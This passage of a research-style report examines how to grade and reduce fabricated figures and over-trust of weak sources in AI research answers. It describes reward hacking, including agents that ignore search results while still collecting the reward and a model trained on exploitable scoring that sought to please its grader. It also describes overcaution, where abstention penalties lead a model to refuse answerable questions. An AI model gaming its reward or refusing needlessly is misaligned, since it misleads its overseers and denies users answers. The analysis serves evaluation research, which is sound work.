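Suppose a good source scores 1 and a poor one scores 0. An answer that cites one good source followed by three poor ones gets 0.48. If the good source comes last, the answer gets 0.12. This difference makes sense if the first source is the main evidence, but a model could also raise its score just by reordering its sources.

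### What developers publish

No developer seems to have published a grader that scores over-trust of secondary sources by name, but one may exist under another description in the long reports, called system cards, that developers release with new models. The unofficial summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists the honesty measures in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. They cover factual recall, questions with false premises, honesty under pressure, and missing inputs that the model needs, but none tests whether the model gave a source too much weight. On missing inputs, the model scored 93.8%, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model. Earlier models had also often fabricated results from tools they had never run, which is close to inventing a supporting figure.

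In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes a related complaint from a later card, where Anthropic observes that Claude Mythos 5.2 has a habit of "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance". This complaint concerns whether a paper fits the argument, and even a reliable paper can fit badly.

The closest thing to a set of criteria for over-trust comes from a research project. *DUET* (2026) develops an agent that solves tasks together with an agent that grades them. Its instructions to the solver, which seem to be for questions about company finances, contain a section on sourcing that is headed as what the work "is judged on". The main rules are these:

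- Cite the strongest primary source that the agent actually retrieved, such as a company filing.
- Use a secondary source only if no primary one is retrievable, name it, and "treat it as lower-confidence".
- Keep words like "confirmed" for figures read in the text of a primary source.
- Never claim that every figure is verified unless the retrieved text shows each one that matters.

The third rule is the most useful for a grader because it ties particular words to particular evidence. An answer would break it by calling MSInfo's 60% "confirmed", but could say "reported by MSInfo, which gives no source". The fourth catches a sweeping sentence at the end that presents every earlier number as reliable, which a claim-by-claim check can miss. The preference for primary sources suits company accounts better than medicine, where a systematic review is often the better source. It could also mean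 favouring a company's press release over a newspaper that had found the release misleading.

### Testing the grader itself

Researchers usually test a grader by comparing its judgements with people's. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a grader and a person agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

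| Grader | Human check | Agreement | How far it traces a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 50 to 100 judgements reviewed during calibration | No figure reported | The cited page |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 100 judgements of support | Correlation of 0.62 | All listed sources |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 100 judgements of confidence | Correlation of 0.72 | Does not apply |
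| Seo and colleagues | 200 samples per classification, three people each | κ of 0.79 to 0.88 | The cited page |
| Xie and colleagues | 200 cells | κ of 0.82 | Experts traced the reference answers in advance |

If half of the statements were supported, the correlation of 0.62 would still mean that the judge and the people disagreed on about one in five. DeepTRACE relied on roughly 80,000 such judgements, which would have cost too much to make by hand.

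High agreement on average can hide errors that all the graders share. A language model that grades sources may put too much trust in the same pages as the model that wrote the answer. Pradhan and Goley found that models often fail to use their ability to spot bad statistics when they combine sources, so a grader should see one claim and one source at a time. Jin and colleagues divided the grading in SourceBench into three separate requests for a similar reason. A grader that reads ten copied pages together might also count them as ten confirmations.

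Shared errors are more likely when the grader and the model it grades come from the same family. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to Anthropic's evaluations, where agreement between related models may only reflect their shared assumptions. The objection also applies to DeepWeb-Bench, because GPT-5.5 graded the answers and also came first, with 33.37%. That ranking may be correct, but checking it would require the grader's agreement with humans for each model separately, since an overall κ could hide a small bias towards one model. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe an older example from chemistry, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 graded its own work and could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones.

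When a second person repeated Ding and colleagues' classification of research systems, agreement was lower on matters of interpretation, such as how much autonomy a system had, than on which materials its developers had released. This suggests that graders should agree more easily on whether a page contains "60%" than on whether an answer sounds too sure of that figure.

A grader can also reward the number of citations. In Seo and colleagues' data, fidelity failures fell from 33.7% of citations in responses with one to five links to 28.2% in those with more than twenty. Over the same range, suitability failures rose from 22.4% to 31.7%. A grader that checked only fidelity would score the long lists higher, although their sources were worse. Counting responses with at least one bad citation tends to favor short lists, because every extra link is another chance to fail. Claude Haiku had the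 lowest rate on that measure, 71.3%, with only 5.3 citations per response.

A grader can also make the opposite error and mark a true figure as fabricated because its link is missing or wrong. Onweller and colleagues' grader can't separate these cases because it gives both absent and contradicted facts a 0. Training a model on that score might discourage it from giving correct figures it knows.

Researchers could test the grader by planting faults in copies of an answer whose figures they have traced by hand. The grader should report fabrication only in the copy with a changed number. A second copy would attribute the same claim to a weaker source, and the grader should report over-trust if the wording stays equally confident. A third would lack the link for a true figure, which the grader should report as a missing citation. A fourth would have ten extra links that add no evidence, and its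 score should not rise. The SMeL Test already uses part of this method, because Ahdritz and Kleiman invented the figures and knew which document contained each one.

### How many flags are right

Even an accurate grader can be wrong about half of the claims it flags. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. It catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 90 unsupported claims and 90 supported ones, so half of its 180 flags are right. That share depends heavily on how common unsupported claims are.

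| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| 306 | 275 | 69 | 80 |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90 |

The third row uses the fidelity failure rate that Seo and colleagues measured. As models make fewer unsupported claims, a smaller share of the same grader's flags are correct. When 10% of claims are unsupported, the grader can wrongly flag only about 1.1% of sound claims if nine in ten of its flags are to be correct.

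Agreement statistics depend on the mix too. The grader in this example would have a κ of 0.80 on a sample in which half the claims were unsupported, but only 0.59 on one where 10% were. Researchers often choose validation samples that contain plenty of each category, so a κ from such a sample may not hold for ordinary answers. It is more useful to publish the share of unsupported claims the grader catches, *s*, and the share of sound claims it wrongly flags, *f*. If it flags a share *o* of all claims, the true share of unsupported claims is

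*b* = (*o* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here the grader flags 18% of the claims, and the formula gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%, the true rate. The uncorrected rate overstates the problem and understates the differences between models. A model with half as many unsupported claims, 5%, would still have 14% of its claims flagged.

A second grader can help if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first grader but its errors are unrelated, rechecking the 180 flags would leave 81 correct and 9 wrong. If it shares all of the first grader's errors, it would confirm all 180, including the 90 that are wrong.

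A person could also review the 180 flags, which takes less than a fifth of the work of reading all 1,000 claims. That would remove the wrong flags but leave 10 unsupported claims among the 820 that the grader passed, so the reviewer should also check a random sample of those 820. A sample of 100 would contain about one unsupported claim on average.

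## What reduces the two failures

Developers can intervene when the software ranks documents, when the model reads them, during training, and after the model drafts an answer. Few remedies address both failures. For example, a reliability score can keep MSInfo's 60% figure out of an answer, but it doesn't stop the model from inventing a figure like 2.7.

### Ranking by reliability as well as relevance

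A common way of ranking pages compares their meaning with the query and ignores who wrote them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied that similarity by a reliability score for the type of source:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*)

Here *q* is the query, *d* the document and *s* its type of source. They set λ by hand:

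| Type of source | λ |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

A blog post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.45, which puts it below a peer-reviewed study with a similarity of 0.50. The software fetches the 15 most similar documents, rescores them and gives the model the five with the highest scores, so rescoring can't help a good study outside those 15. The method adds very little computation because it needs no extra call to a language model.

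The researchers tried ten medical queries on a collection of 120 health documents. The share of the top five documents that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%, but a document counted as relevant if it matched the topic, whether or not it was true. The researchers had also planted ten documents with misleading medical claims, labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. The planted documents' share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14. These documents took fewer places for four queries and more for two.

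The improvement was small even though the labels correctly identified the weak sources. Misleading documents with false labels were harder to suppress. Pages on the open web carry no such labels, so the software would have to guess the source type from the address or text.

Like a grader that rates sources by type, this formula would favour the commissioner's statement that half of small firms close after a cyberattack. With a λ of 0.90, against 0.50 for MSInfo's post, the statement would rank higher unless the post was more than 1.8 times as similar to the query.

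Scores can also come from a source's track record. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that relies on user feedback to raise a source's score when it contributes to correct answers and lower it after errors. This avoids fixed assumptions about blogs and governments, but people who ask a research question often can't tell whether the answer is right, so a user who found the 60% figure convincing would raise MSInfo's score.

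### Estimating credibility while reading

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate credibility from how well the retrieved documents agree, so they need no labels. Their software turns each document into a vector and assumes that an unobserved "true" document lies close to most of them. If δ is the squared distance between two documents, the squared distance from document A to the true one is

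*d*(A) = ½ × (δ(A,B) + δ(A,C) − δ(B,C))

and A's credibility is 1/*d*(A). Suppose A and B are similar, with δ = 2, while C is at δ = 9 from both. Then *d*(A) is 1 and *d*(C) is 8, so A counts as eight times as credible as C.

One version of CrEst adds these ratings to the prompt, and the other uses them to scale the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each document influences the answer. The table shows the average accuracy of three small open models over four sets of short factual questions. InstructRAG is an existing method that prompts the model to reason about each document's relevance.

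| Method | Mistral 7B (%) | Mistral Nemo (%) | Gemma 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | 59.3 | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| InstructRAG | 59.8 | 72.8 | 42.0 |
| CrEst, ratings in the prompt | 63.4 | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| CrEst, scaled attention | 61.4 | 62.2 | 49.1 |
| CrEst, scaled attention, with InstructRAG | 76.0 | 79.0 | 41.3 |

Used alone, CrEst improved every average, although InstructRAG did better with Mistral Nemo. Combining the two gave the best results on both Mistral models but left Gemma slightly worse than with no remedy. The prompt version is slower because it queries the model once for each method of computing the vectors. The attention version needs access to the model's internals, which commercial products don't usually provide. The test counted a response as accurate if it contained the correct answer, so it wouldn't penalise an invented figure alongside that answer.

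Copying raises a document's credibility under this formula. If A and B were identical, δ(A,B) and *d*(A) would both be 0, and A's credibility would have no upper limit. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but consider this rare. It may be rare for trivia questions, but it is much less rare for the 60% figure or a topic that only propaganda sites cover. Removing copies first, as Metales and colleagues did with news reports, would help only with copies that the software recognises.

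*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) scores each page separately for relevance and credibility. If its research agent finds a relevant page with low credibility, it searches for an authoritative source to check the claim. This is a better response to MSInfo's post than ranking the post lower, because the agent might discover that the figure has no origin.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the agent without the mechanism that uses these scores to choose its next search. The agent then made 22% more searches, and the quality of its reports fell by about two points out of 100. Language models judged the quality, and their ratings didn't measure how often the agent relied on a weak source.

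### Source labels in training

Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that models over-trust weak sources partly because their training text has no source labels. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, added such labels to the training text of models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters. They put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the top for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the models would also work without it.

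The labels made training more efficient and added almost no computation. A model with 1.6 billion parameters performed as well after training on 160 billion tokens with labels as it did after 240 billion without them. The labels could also steer the finished model. It answered 60.9% of a set of commonsense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's.

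An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved some results, so a label can affect what the model writes even without a real site behind it. Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. They didn't test whether the model prefers the more reliable document when two disagree. They released their models, so someone could check Ahdritz and Kleiman's explanation directly by giving the SMeL Test to a model trained with labels and one trained without them.

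Labelling documents by quality seems less useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training, while scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. Labels can also make a model worse at inferring hidden context from little text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this in experiments with artificial grammars, where labels therefore improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones.

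A model can also learn to name the origin of its answers, which might help with figures it recalls from training. *DebugLM* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do this, and the model named the right dataset 95.9% of the time on average. The task was probably easy, since there were only five datasets and simple word matching identified the right one 94.4% of the time. Naming a dataset is also much less informative than naming the study a percentage came from.

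### Rewarding abstention

Developers can use the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, which penalises wrong answers but not abstentions, as a training reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty suits only one confidence threshold, so an earlier project trained a separate model for each penalty. The paper describes how to train one model to follow different confidence targets instead. This would suit research reports, because a claim about a drug dose needs more certainty than one about the age of a building.

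The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely lowering accuracy, particularly in larger models.

A fixed penalty treats a hesitant mistake and a confident one alike. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, reward an answer according to its confidence *c*, measured by the average probability of its tokens:

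reward = 2*y* − 1 − 0.5 × (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30%.

The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If the model abstains in two of eight attempts, answers correctly in one and wrongly in five, abstaining earns about +0.44, because the model probably can't answer the question. If five answers were right and one wrong, abstaining would earn about −0.44. Zhang and colleagues report that this reward reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions, in tests where the models had documents to read.

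Rewards for matching a reference answer should discourage fabricated figures more than over-trust, because they don't depend on where the model got its answer. If the reference answer came from a weak page, training would reward the model for repeating that answer.

Nobody seems to have published a test of these rewards on a leading 2026 model, and the closest evidence comes from studies of prompts. Naboulsi describes a 2026 study in which explicit permission to abstain raised frontier models' abstention rate on science problems from 0% to as much as 27.3%. In Naboulsi's own test, similar permission produced almost no abstention in open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts and tasks also differed, so model size may not explain the gap.

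### When a penalty teaches a model to refuse

A penalty for wrong answers can make a model refuse questions it can answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions. They set the penalty high enough that answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering, measured across 500 easy questions, fell from 100% to under 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

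Questions share the model's parameters, so what it learns from hard questions also affects how it handles easy ones. The push on the probability *p* of answering is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at *p* = 0.001. The usual safeguard, a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, shrinks by the same factor, so once the model almost never answers, little pushes it to start again. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching only the reward would see an improvement. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

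A larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten steps. It stayed near zero for about 6,000 steps before it recovered on many of the questions.

The researchers avoid this collapse by making the model answer every question during training and report a confidence *c*. Each answer earns 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus 2 points if it is right. The product withholds low-confidence answers only after deployment. The 2 points are essential because, without them, a model that is right 30% of the time and honestly reports 30% confidence would average 0.79 points per answer, while one that deliberately answered wrong and reported zero confidence would get 1.

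With this scoring, the small model answered 78% to 81% of the questions at the chosen threshold, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The questions were short and closed-book, and the researchers measured the model's confidence from its internal activity instead of its words. They also think the collapse may not occur when documents make most questions answerable, which could explain why other projects have trained abstention successfully.

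### Requiring a quotation for every figure

After the model drafts an answer, software can require it to support each figure with a passage quoted word for word from a saved page. Ordinary text matching can confirm that the passage is on the page and contains the number. A person or second model then checks that the passage describes the same quantity, population and period as the draft. If the passage fails, the system can search again or replace the figure with a statement that it found none.

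This rule would remove the "2.7 times as likely" in Illustration B unless a retrieved page contained it. It would still allow the 60% in Illustration A unless the system also traced the quoted figure to its origin. Calculated figures need an exception, or the rule would delete Sanabria's 4,291 closures. The system could accept such a figure if it quoted the inputs, 60% and 7,152 breaches, and showed the multiplication.

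Some systems record evidence earlier, while reading or writing. *GenProve* (2026) trains a model to attach the supporting source sentences to each sentence it writes. VeriTrace's agent saves word-for-word quotations as it reads, and its writer receives the relevant ones for each section. The next table compares VeriTrace with other systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks.

| System | Report quality | Effective citations | Citation accuracy (%) |
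|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 49.71 | 165.34 | 78.30 |
| WebWeaver | 50.62 | 166.73 | 78.25 |
| FS-Researcher | 53.94 | 139.91 | 76.17 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.45 | 39.79 | 75.01 |
| VeriTrace with DeepSeek V4 | 55.77 | 235.66 | 73.28 |
| VeriTrace with Qwen3.5 27B | 52.60 | 134.20 | 68.46 |

VeriTrace with DeepSeek produced the best reports and the most effective citations, but four other systems cited more accurately. Saving quotations evidently doesn't ensure that the writer stays faithful to them, and Zhao and colleagues say their system can't fully prevent citations from drifting from their sources. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saving quotations, because the systems use different models and nobody ran VeriTrace without that step. Citation accuracy measures whether the cited pages support the sentences, so none of these numbers measures how many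 figures are true.

### The costs of overcorrection

A system that distrusts secondary sources too strongly will reject good ones. A rule that accepts only original studies would exclude systematic reviews and a newspaper investigation that exposed errors in an agency's official report. Under the reliability scores of Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, the newspaper's page would need to be 1.2 times as similar to the query as the agency's account to tie with it.

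Favouring large institutions fails most clearly when the question is about the institution itself. Seo and colleagues scored sources separately for each subject. A developer who can't do that could at least avoid favouring an institution's claims about its own performance.

Too much abstention is easy to miss because it can raise a model's score on some common measures. Zhang and colleagues use one called truthfulness, which counts both right answers and abstentions as successes. They also use precision, the accuracy of the answers the model does give. The next table shows both measures for three imaginary models, each asked 100 questions.

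| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision (%) | Truthfulness (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 5 | 35 | 92 | 95 | 55 |
| Abstains almost always | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 5 |

The model that answers almost no questions gets perfect scores for precision and truthfulness, so developers also need to report the share of questions a model answers. Ordinary models also abstain unnecessarily. In preliminary tests, Zhang and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model sometimes abstained on some questions that it answered correctly in most of its other attempts.

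Hedging can be just as unhelpful. "Some sources suggest that a number of small firms may be affected" contains no false figure, but it gives a worried owner no useful information. If a model adds "may" to every claim, readers can't distinguish a census figure from a vendor's guess. Qualifications are useful when the model explains what is wrong with the evidence.

### Training a model against a grader

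Developers can use any of these checks as a training reward, but the model may then learn to satisfy the check without doing what they wanted. Suppose a grader gives one point for each supported citation. A report with 10 citations, all supported, gets 10 points, while a report with 45 citations gets 30 points even if the other 15 are unsupported. Rewarding the share of supported citations instead would favour a report that cites only a few obvious facts.

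*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in research agents. Developers often reward these agents for correctly formatted search calls and a correct final answer. An agent can earn both rewards by making a search, ignoring the results and answering from memory, in which case changing the retrieved text has no effect on its answer. Ma and colleagues also found that one agent, DeepResearcher, used a narrower range of search tools as training went on.

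Their remedy makes the agent state at each step whether the last results helped and cite the passages it used. Part of the reward requires only that the cited passages exist, which an agent could satisfy by citing something irrelevant. For another part, which is harder to cheat, the software damages a passage the agent called helpful and asks again whether it helped. If the probability of "helpful" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the agent earns 0.6, and if it doesn't change, the agent earns nothing. The researchers report less of this behaviour, but the reward tests whether an agent uses its evidence, not whether that evidence is reliable, so an agent that relied completely on MSInfo's post could earn the full reward.

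Naboulsi could not show that rewarding the number of citations had caused models to fabricate references. Research outside citation gives more direct evidence that models can learn to exploit a flawed reward. Naboulsi describes a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with exploitable scoring. The model's reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader in 27% of attempts, and its bad behaviour spread to unrelated tasks. Many of the standard evaluations still rated it as well behaved as before. Developers who train against a citation grader should therefore test the resulting model with a different grader from the one used in training, on answers whose figures people have traced by hand.
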